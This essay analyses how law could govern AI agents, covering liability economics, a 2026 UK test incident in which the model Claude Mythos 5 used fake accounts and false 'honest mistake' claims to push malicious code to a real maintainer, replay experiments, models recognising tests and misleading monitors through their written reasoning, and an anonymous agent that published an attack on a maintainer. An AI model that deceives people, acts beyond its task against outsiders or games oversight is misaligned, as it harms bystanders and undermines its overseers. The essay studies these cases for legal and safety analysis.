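A company that expects to pay damages will look for the cheapest way to reduce them. Suppose lawsuits over suicides cost a developer $200 million a year. A filter would cost $10 million and prevent 70% of them, saving $140 million. Retraining the model to be less ingratiating would prevent 80%, saving $160 million, but it would cost $100 million, mostly because some customers would leave. The developer would therefore install the filter. Retraining would then cost $100 million to remove $48 million of the remaining $60 million in claims, so the developer would not retrain the model.

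This is a problem only if the model causes harms other than suicide. An ingratiating model may also encourage a man to put his savings into a hopeless business, or agree with a woman that her sister is plotting against her. Few of these people will sue, and fewer will win. Since the developer does not pay for their losses, it has no financial reason to count them when it compares the filter with retraining.

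Employers make the same calculation. The broadband company could install software that transfers any call containing certain words, and never speak to the worker about what she did. It would probably speak to her anyway, because that costs almost nothing, whereas changing a model's disposition without making it worse at other things can be expensive.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a way to make companies account for more of the harm they might cause. It focuses on *uninsurable* risks, which are disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer is worth $500 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its expected liability is only $50 million a year.

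No court could collect the other $950 million after the disaster. Weil would have courts collect it beforehand, as punitive damages in smaller cases where a model shows the same kind of failing. In one of Weil's examples, a company asks an AI system to recruit patients for a risky drug trial, and the system uses deception and coercion. The patients' injuries are limited, but a system that does this might have done something far worse. If ten such cases came up each year, each would carry $95 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. Retraining the model would then be much more attractive than adding a filter for drug trials, which wouldn't prevent deception in other tasks.

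The logic is sound, but it would be hard to apply in the United States. Courts there generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. If the patients' injuries came to $5 million, the limit would be roughly $45 million, less than half of what Weil's formula requires in this example. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

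Weil's approach also requires a court to decide which small harms reveal a dangerous disposition. Deceiving patients plausibly reveals one, but it is much less clear that a companion app's declarations of love to a lonely boy indicate a risk of catastrophe, however serious the harm to him.

### Whether the training carries over

If the developer does decide to retrain, its engineers will naturally start with conversations like the ones in the lawsuit. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar approach on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Their test consisted of fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training on similar dilemmas improved the model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits.

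Less direct training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise *people* facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. These experiments did not concern suicidal users, so they are only indirect evidence about what OpenAI or Character achieved. But they suggest that a company can make the improvement a court will look for without changing much else about how the model behaves.

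Anthropic's more recent assessment, *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is more pessimistic. In it, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The effects of training can also spread too far. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without telling the user, and the model began praising tyrants and giving malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. Engineers therefore cannot assume that training a model in one context will affect only that context, or that it will carry over to others.

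OpenAI described one such failure on the day the Raines sued, saying that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. Adam had been talking to ChatGPT for months. A model that responds well to a first mention of suicide, as OpenAI says ChatGPT often did, may respond differently after hundreds of messages.

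A firm can remove the behaviour it was sued over without removing the disposition that caused it. Suppose a model tends to tell unhappy people that it understands them better than anyone else does, and its developer trains it to give a crisis number whenever someone mentions suicide. The model may do this every time and still tell a widow who never mentions suicide that her children don't really listen to her. This could happen even if the developer acted in good faith, because it may have looked only at the conversations its lawyers sent.

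People also sometimes replace one kind of misconduct with another. A car salesman whose manager catches him lying about a car's mileage may start lying about accidents instead. His manager will suspect this, because most people are familiar with salesmen like him. A developer has less experience to draw on, but it can test the model on thousands of invented conversations, including ones about loneliness, money and medication that are unlike anything in the lawsuit.

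The evidence on OpenAI's models is mixed. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5 went from mostly encouraging a simulated user's delusions in August 2025 to mostly challenging them in October. Between those tests, the Raines sued OpenAI over suicide, not delusions. But OpenAI had also trained the model on conversations about delusions, so this apparently broad improvement does not show that lessons about suicide carried over to anything else.

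A court could look for a broader change when it approves a settlement or orders a remedy. Volkswagen had to test its cars on the road because it had learned to pass the laboratory test. A court could similarly require a developer to let outside experts choose new situations after training, and to report how the model acts in them. The experts would review conduct, as in the hidden-motives reply, but in conversations the developer could not prepare for.

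### Training agents to obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues would regulate an AI agent's disposition directly. They offer their proposal as a complement to making developers and users pay for what agents do, mainly for high-stakes settings where liability is weak. In those settings, the law would require developers to build agents with "a strong motivation to obey the law". An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them.

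Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each statute into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language and look up changes in the law, and that they could consult a lawyer in hard cases. AI companies already tell their agents to follow the law.

They explain the difference this would make using the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man." In 1897 Holmes advised law students to look at the law as a bad man does, who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. An *AI henchman*, their term for an agent loyal to its user but not to the law, would likewise treat a legal rule as a risk to weigh against its user's goals, while a law-following agent would treat the rule as a reason in itself to comply.

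Holmes's bad man is also the best example for the hidden-motives reply. He obeys when the penalty is high enough, so law has always coped with him without having to make him good. Kolt's argument suggests that an AI agent could be harder to govern, because penalties may not deter it at all. They may deter its developer, but a developer that thinks like the bad man will spend only enough to avoid the next judgment, which may mean adding a filter rather than changing how the model is trained.

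Developers with a duty to build law-following agents would still face the difficulties of training. Obedience to law is also a disposition, and a model could learn to obey only in the cases its developer tests. *Teaching Claude Why* gives some reason for hope, because training on principles and reasons carried over to new situations better than training on particular cases. A statute cannot guarantee the same result for every model, so regulators would still need to test how models act in unfamiliar situations.

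Making chatbots follow the law would also not prevent much of what these families complain about. A law-following chatbot should refuse to encourage someone to kill himself, which is a crime in many American states, but it is usually legal for a chatbot to flatter a boy until he prefers its company to his friends'. O'Keefe and colleagues mean core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which are meant to stop an agent from defrauding or injuring people and contain very little about how to be a good companion to a lonely 14-year-old.

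## The UK test incident: whether law relies on a shared human nature

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that in late July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, sent code to a small software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The project and its maintainer had no part in the exercise. After an outside programmer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried again, while accounts under invented names pressed the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer never accepted it.

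If a person had done this, a prosecutor would want to establish what she knew and intended. The main offences in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, require that she knew she had no authority to act as she did. According to the hidden-motives reply, courts infer knowledge and intention from conduct, so they don't need to read minds. But this inference may work only because the judge, jurors and defendant all have the same kind of mind.

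### What conduct alone revealed

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of them, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence that they had harmed anyone. Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and acted this way in nine of them, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

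The institute tested the models under unusual conditions. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete within the rules, though Mythos 5 sometimes went outside the exercise even when it had everything it needed.

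Security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. Like the maintainer who refused the code, they judged what the agent was doing and did not need to know why. If the code had damaged someone's computer, a negligence claim against the institute would not have depended on the model's motive either. A court would have asked whether a careful tester would have left the internet connection open, and the institute has admitted it did not reconsider that choice quickly enough as models improved.

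It was much harder to establish what the model had believed. Its written reasoning called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Yet Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the model as concluding, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine." The model then continued the attack.

### One situation, replayed with different facts

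UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines whether the model failed to act as intended and to respect its limits, as well as what was wrong with the test. The institute's researchers could investigate the model's behaviour by putting it back in the same situation, which no detective can do with a suspect.

On a long task, a model runs out of room for everything it has read and written, so it writes a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. The model continued from each version while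 another program simulated the replies it received, so nothing reached the outside world. The researchers did 225 runs, 25 at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16. Separately, they stopped the model and asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was allowed.

About four additions were enough for Mythos 5 to say more often than not, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But these facts about the victim had no measurable effect on its conduct. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (If the true rate were below 89%, this result would occur less than one time in twenty.) When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling the model outright not to attack, this stopped most of the attacks, but the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

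The experiment has some limits. It counts preparing for an attack as "continuing the attack", and the model was already far into the task when each run began. The new facts and the order appeared in the model's notes, not in instructions from whoever set the task, and a model may give its notes less weight.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even though they answered, when asked, that this would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear only in Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack at all.

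The models' reasons were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 17% it argued that a proper exercise would never send it to attack a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one, although nobody had sent it to attack the maintainer. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although the date was correct.

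The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, because the model seems to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identifies the same fault in earlier incidents, along with a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

### Stable, uniform and safe

Hill offers a general reason to treat such an agent differently from a person. Replying to Zerilli and colleagues' double-standard argument, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that an AI system may be as transparent as a human, but argues that the nature of the hidden processes is what matters. People's hidden processes evolved slowly, in similar environments, and we have observed them for a long time. Hill concludes that human opacity is tolerable because those processes are stable, uniform and safe.

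Hill uses a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paper clips turns the universe into them. No human manager would do this, however little we know about her brain. In a much smaller, real example, Mythos 5 was asked to find some data and tried to deceive a stranger.

The institute's figures support Hill on stability and uniformity, since a person who studied one model closely would have learned little about the next. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios similar to the original exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, but the next version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same increase in tests that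 the institute ran before GPT-6 Astra's public release.

Hill's description of human thinking as "safe" is harder to defend. Hill means that it will not lead to the destruction of humanity, which is a low standard. People have also done what Mythos 5 did. In 2024 a programmer discovered that a contributor using the name Jia Tan had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the tool, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control.

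The motives differ. Most investigators would suspect that Jia Tan worked for a spy agency or a criminal gang, because people rarely go to such trouble for nothing. Mythos 5 stood to gain only the solution to an exercise, so an investigator who began by asking who would profit from the malicious code would have looked in the wrong place.

Hill's conclusion, that AI systems should be more transparent than people, is also more modest than the case for writing values into law. Hill concedes that there might be no relevant difference between AI and people if there were one kind of AI that changed as slowly as people do and long observation had made it as predictable. The problem is then a lack of experience with AI, which regulators can partly remedy by testing.

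### What Hart thought law takes for granted

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a different reason why law might depend on human nature. He listed some obvious facts about people and argued that, given those facts and a general wish to survive, any workable legal system must contain certain rules, which he called the *minimum content of natural law*.

People are vulnerable, so law has to restrict violence. They are also roughly equal. Even the strongest person has to sleep, so nobody can dominate everyone else for long, and this gives everyone some reason to accept limits on what they do to others. Their altruism is limited, too. They care about others too little to do without rules against harming one another, but enough to keep such rules.

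An AI agent does not fit this description well, since deleting one copy leaves the others running and none of them sleeps. Law made for people can still apply to it. Hart was explaining why legal systems have the rules they do, and the potential victims of AI agents are as vulnerable as ever, so a rule against planting malicious code is just as necessary when a model plants it.

The difficulty is enforcement. Hart thought penalties work inside a country because most people cooperate willingly and can together overpower those who don't. He observed that international law has no effective system of sanctions partly because countries, unlike people, are very unequal in strength. AI agents are still weak enough for people to overpower. The institute needed an hour to stop every run. If developers built an agent that nobody could stop, a court that ruled against it would be like a small country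 with a judgment against a superpower. This is a strong argument for settling such an agent's dispositions before anyone releases it, but it applies to very few of the systems in this debate.

### How jurors infer intention

Suppose a man fires a loaded gun at his neighbour from two metres away and says he only meant to frighten him. The jurors will probably disbelieve him, because they know what they would have expected to happen. In England, the Criminal Justice Act 1967 requires them to decide what he intended by drawing proper inferences from all the evidence. In the United States, the judge may not draw that inference for the jury. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jurors might have thought this meant the prosecution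 did not have to prove intention.

Jurors use the same knowledge of people to test excuses. Suppose a human hacker says she thought the maintainer was a fictional character. For many English offences, an honest mistake about the facts is a defence even if it was unreasonable. But the more unreasonable the mistake, the less likely a jury is to believe she really made it. Few adults would exchange messages with a man for days and still think he was fictional.

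This way of testing an excuse does not work for Mythos 5. If a human defendant said she knew the situation was fake because her calendar showed 2026, jurors would assume she was lying or ill. A model trained mostly on older text might really treat the date as suspicious, or it might produce the remark only because it sounds like a reason. Jurors' own experience doesn't help them decide between these explanations, so an absurd excuse from a model is not good evidence of a guilty mind.

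The closest legal idea is *wilful blindness*. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, like a courier who refuses to look inside a suitcase. Mythos 5 instead resembled a courier who opens the suitcase, sees white powder and persuades herself that it is flour. A jury might well convict her, but only because it would not believe she had persuaded herself.

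Ayres and Balkin would avoid the inquiry by presuming that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. *Sandstrom* would not protect the program, which has no right to a fair trial, but it might protect a company that prosecutors charged on the basis of the program's presumed intention. The presumption is therefore easier to defend in civil cases, where the company stands to lose only money.

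### Psychopaths, children and elephants

Law already deals with people whose minds differ from those of jurors. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser reported in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010) that a small group of psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, so their problem was evidently not in their moral judgment. Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between judgment and conduct, and courts have never needed to resolve that gap before convicting a psychopath. The Model Penal Code's insanity defence even excludes conditions that appear only as repeated criminal or antisocial behaviour.

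Still, psychopaths make up perhaps 1% of adults, and they want money and freedom as much as anyone. The police who catch them and the neighbours who testify against them are mostly not psychopaths. Every copy of Mythos 5 has the same tendencies, so if a company used it for all its security work, the whole department would share those tendencies.

For young children, the law relies on adults instead. In *Carmarthenshire County Council v. Lewis* (1955), a four-year-old wandered out of a nursery school onto a road, and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. Britain's highest court held the council liable for letting him get out, without asking what the boy had intended. The case is a good model for the institute's position, except that everyone knows small children run into roads, while the institute did not anticipate that its agents would act against real people.

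The law of dangerous animals relies even less on a shared human nature. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog upset a circus elephant, which chased it and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was tame and no more dangerous than a cow. The circus still had to pay, because keepers of a dangerous species are strictly liable and elephants count as one. England's Animals Act 1971 preserves this rule. For species not classed as dangerous, such as dogs, liability usually depends on whether the keeper knew of the trait that made the animal dangerous.

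This rule is the best precedent for the hidden-motives reply, because it works without any account of the elephant's mind, which is much stranger to a judge than a burglar's. But it depends on a different kind of experience. Lawmakers can classify elephants as dangerous and cows as not because next year's elephants will be like this year's. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 seem more like two species, so a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date.

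A legislature could deal with this by classifying agents by what they can do. It might make operators strictly liable for any agent that can act on the open internet without supervision, even a well-behaved one, just as the circus was liable for a tame elephant. The agent's unpredictability would then be a reason for the rule rather than an obstacle to it. But compensation alone does not prevent escapes, and Britain also requires most private owners of dangerous wild animals to have a licence.

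An AI's unfamiliar psychology is therefore a serious objection to applying rules that depend on intention or knowledge, but a weak objection to applying strict liability, duties of supervision and licensing.

### How unfamiliar the model is

Unlike elephants, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their mistakes may be more like ours than Hill allows. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find reasons that seem good enough to convince an impartial observer. Mythos 5 also produced reasons, and most of them could appear in a human excuse, though the remark about the date would seem out of place.

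People also do things that they say are wrong. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment, in 1963, 26 of 40 men gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts because a researcher told them to continue. Students who only heard a description of the experiment predicted that hardly anyone would go that far. If an agent does something it says is wrong, that does not prove its mind is alien.

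But people respond to the victim in a way that the model did not. When Milgram put the stranger in the same room as the participant, the share who gave the maximum shock fell from 65% to 40%. Perry and colleagues (2020) re-examined Milgram's records and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. In the institute's replays, Mythos 5 continued just as often when the evidence that the victim was real became overwhelming. The comparison is not exact, because a line in a summary is much less vivid than a man shouting in pain. Even so, this difference in response is a better reason than the gap alone for calling the model's psychology unfamiliar.

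### Evidence that no defendant leaves

Milgram's results showed how people in general behave, but not what a particular participant would have done under different conditions. The institute could test this for Mythos 5 itself by changing one condition and running the model again, just as one can change one fact on a CV and rerun a hiring model.

The replays bear on the defence of honest mistake. A defendant who relies on it implies that she would have stopped if she had known the truth. No court can check this for a human. The replays make this check possible for Mythos 5, and the truth would probably have made no difference. A legislature that wanted to keep a mental element for AI agents could use as a substitute a test of whether the agent would have acted differently with the correct information. The test does not require a theory of how models form beliefs, but it shows a disposition,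 not what the model believed during the incident.

Investigators can also search an agent's past far more thoroughly than a person's. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of model activity, carried out after earlier incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then read more closely. It found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. The UK institute has searched about 40,000 records of its own earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

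Those records include the model's written reasoning, which can mislead whoever reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning made its conduct look acceptable. A monitor that ignored the reasoning and checked only whether the model had contacted outsiders would have been harder to mislead.

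Researchers can sometimes look past a model's written reasoning to its *activations*, the internal patterns of numbers that produce its answers. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. An investigator might use one to ask whether Mythos 5 was representing the maintainer as a real person when it attacked. If so, its claim that the maintainer was a character would look more like an excuse than a mistake.

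Some evidence suggests that methods of this general kind can expose a hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal, and asked four teams to investigate it. Three found the objective, partly by examining the model's internals. The fourth team did not find it, and could only talk to the model, as most plaintiffs would.

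Courts have no comparable tool for people. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to admit a brain scan that supposedly showed a defendant was telling the truth. A translation of a model's activations might deserve the same caution for now, because the translator is also a language model and can write clear English that is wrong. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that such tools were useful enough to base some of its monitors on but not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A judge could reasonably ask how often a tool had been right about models whose aims the tester already knew.

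### Models that recognise a test

A replay is good evidence only if the model acts as it would in a real situation. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, so the test will make it look worse than it is. If it thinks someone is checking its behaviour, it may hold back and look better than it is.

GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning included a statement that the replies it was getting were fake in 89% of the institute's runs, so its 32% attack rate may overestimate how often it would attack real people. The attacks still went beyond its instructions. The results for Mythos 5 are more reliable because it mentioned a possible test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs, although it identified the exercise as one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what it was for.

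The newer Anthropic models' results are the hardest to interpret, because these models attacked much less but also recognised the test much more often. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the test. A court deciding whether a developer had corrected a fault would face the same question, which Volkswagen's laboratory results also raised.

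Asking the model does not help much. OpenAI found that one of its models showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful conduct as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as unreal. This is sensible, and close to how a judge would treat a man who fired a gun at several people and said he had thought it was a toy.

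The original nine runs are still the strongest evidence against Mythos 5, because the people it acted against were real. The institute no longer leaves internet access open by default in these tests, so future evidence involving real people will have to come from agents deployed on the internet for an ordinary purpose.

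## MJ Rathbun: an agent whose operator stayed anonymous

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from a GitHub account called MJ Rathbun. The account belonged to an AI agent, which researched him and published an 1,100-word attack on his character on its blog. Unlike the investigators in the UK test incident, who knew which institute had started the agents, Shambaugh had no idea who had started this one.

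### What the operator admitted

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and accounts and lets it work unattended. Shambaugh described the episode in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Activity records posted there show the agent's account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The agent published its attack on him eight hours into that period.

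The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own virtual machine and accounts. The operator switched it between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. Most of the operator's messages were only a few words long, and when the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first.

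The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. They said that when the agent reported the backlash, they only told it to "act more professional". They did not explain why they left it running for another six days.

A plain-English file set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to support free speech, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

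Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, because it had produced long, researched posts faster than a person could and its style was unlike the operator's. He gave a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, since nobody could check the operator's story, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote its more combative instructions. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about not backing down appeared.

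These details would matter in court. An operator who ordered the attack would be an ordinary defendant in a defamation case. One who wrote the combative lines and then stopped paying attention would arguably have been careless. One whose agent rewrote its own instructions would have a better defence, though leaving such an agent unsupervised may also be careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) distinguishes this kind of "autonomous drift" from using an agent purely as a tool and from planning with it. In all three cases, however, Shambaugh would have had to sue the same person, whose name he did not know.

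### Whom Shambaugh could have sued

Each possible defendant presents a different obstacle:

- **The operator.** American courts let a plaintiff sue an unnamed "John Doe" and demand account records from companies such as GitHub. To protect anonymous speech, they usually want evidence of a sound claim first, and the records may lead only to a throwaway email address. The post did contain factual errors, which would help a defamation claim, but insults and guesses about someone's motives usually count as opinion.
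- **The model developers.** They can pay, but Shambaugh would have to show whose model wrote the attack. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, who could not prove which of them had hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court held both liable unless one could clear himself. That rule requires both to have been careless, and a company whose model only fixed bugs that week did nothing wrong.
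- **OpenClaw's developers.** They gave away a general tool, and a court would probably hesitate to blame them for one user's settings. Product liability also mostly covers injury and property damage, not reputation.
- **GitHub.** A federal statute, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what others post on them.
- **The agent.** It has no legal existence. As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out, AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court.

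Finding the operator might have cost Shambaugh more than he could recover. He immediately recognised that the author was an AI agent and quickly published his own account, which limited the damage. Someone who knew less about AI agents might have lost a job offer without learning why.

In a second incident that week, unlike the first, the people responsible were known. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published AI-invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they could direct their anger at the site and the reporter.

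### When it does not pay to be careful

The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why people who cannot pay for the harm they cause take too little care. Suppose a company runs an agent with a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Safeguards costing $500,000 would cut the chance to 1% and the expected harm from $2 million to $1 million, so they are worth twice what they cost.

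A company that can pay, and that victims will certainly identify, saves that whole $1 million in expected damages and buys the safeguards. A company with only $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, however much harm it does. The same arithmetic applies to a rich company that victims can trace only one time in ten:

| Company | Expected damages without safeguards | With safeguards | Saving |
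|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay, always traced | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $20 million in assets, always traced | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Can pay, traced one time in ten | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $20 million in assets, traced one time in ten | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Only the first company spends the $500,000 on safeguards. If victims always trace a company, it needs at least $50 million in assets for the safeguards to pay for themselves. If a company can pay in full, the safeguards pay for themselves only when the chance of being traced is at least 50%.

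Multiplying the damages by ten to make up for poor tracing would lead to the deterrence trap Coffee described, since few companies could pay $1 billion. Higher damages also give operators more reason to hide. Arbel and colleagues observe that even well-meaning users will prefer their agents to be hard to trace, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability. MJ Rathbun's operator could become harder to trace just by switching providers and withholding a name.

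The usual alternative to liability is to regulate before harm occurs. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules have an advantage over liability when those who cause harm cannot pay for it or will probably escape a lawsuit. For example, a rule that an agent's operator must approve posts about named people would apply regardless of the operator's assets, but a regulator would still have to find the operator to enforce it.

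### Agents with nobody behind them

Shruti Rajagopalan sorts AI agents into three kinds by who is behind them, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution. In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent. The second has a separate developer and deployer, both known. The third has no identifiable developer or deployer.

Waymo's robotaxis belong to the first kind, and the hiring software that employers license from Workday belongs to the second. OpenAI's agents also belonged to the first kind when they attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in 2026. Investigators eventually traced that attack to the company. MJ Rathbun was close to the third kind, and in practice it stayed there even after its operator came forward, because the operator remained anonymous and a court could not summon them.

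Rajagopalan tests five legal doctrines on these deployments and finds that all of them fail for the third kind, because nobody is there to bear responsibility. It is easy to see why:

- **Agency law** makes a principal answer for an agent acting on its behalf. Without a known principal, a court has nobody to whom it can attribute the act.
- **Product liability** needs a maker or seller. When a stranger has altered and combined several free models, it may be impossible to say who made the product.
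- **Enterprise liability** puts the cost of an activity's accidents on the business that profits from it, so it needs a business.
- **Negligence** needs a person whose conduct a court can judge.
- **Strict liability** needs a defendant too. The rule that made a circus pay for its tame elephant would have been useless to the injured woman if nobody had known whose elephant it was.

The last of these matters most for the hidden-motives reply, because strict liability was its best answer to the problem of an alien mind. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can use existing doctrines of agency and corporate attribution instead of making AI a legal person. Their argument is persuasive for Rajagopalan's first two kinds of deployment, but in the third a court has nobody to whom it could attribute the agent's conduct.

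Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson call an agent *untethered* if nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or institution. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) lists some causes. The owner may die, live in North Korea or hide behind a shell company. An agent may also start other agents, which start more, until nobody can connect the last to the first. In 2026, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, asked a group of lawyers to study who bears the loss when an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards. IMDA also said that how greater autonomy affects accountability is an open question.

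### Thin identity, thick identity and companies run by AI

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a victim like Shambaugh might ask about. *Thin identity* connects an AI's action to a human who may be held responsible for it. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the one that misbehaved.

They explain the second with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing only one is useless, so the law has to punish both. The right unit to punish therefore depends on what the agents want.

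That unit is hard to identify for MJ Rathbun. The models changed from time to time, while the account and the memory files stayed. A penalty aimed at one model would have missed the others, and closing the account would not have stopped anyone from copying the files to a new account.

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI systems run. The state would record the owners and issue a secret digital key. Whoever holds the key could spend the company's money, sign its contracts, and give other agents narrower permissions. One agent might be able to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check an agent's permission against a public register in a fraction of a second. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the permissions back to the company and its owners.

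This supplies thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to follow because agents need money and computing power to achieve anything. An agent that holds the key has a reason to share control only with agents that want the same things, since the company pays for whatever they do. Companies whose agents choose badly will run out of money and disappear. The survivors should then behave like single agents with coherent goals and avoid lawbreaking that would cost them assets.

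The proposal has some serious problems:

- An agent may not respond to losses as a business would. Kolt doubts that incentives will work on AI agents, and an agent that pursues one task for three days may never consider its company's balance.
- Selection works too slowly to protect early victims. MJ Rathbun needed eight hours to do its harm, and a company that destroys something irreplaceable cannot be taught by going bankrupt.
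- The owners would normally have limited liability, so a company with $1,000 in the bank would be judgment-proof from the start.
- Agents that own property might accumulate so much of it that people lose control of the economy. Arbel and colleagues list this among the objections to their plan, under the heading of AI oligarchy.

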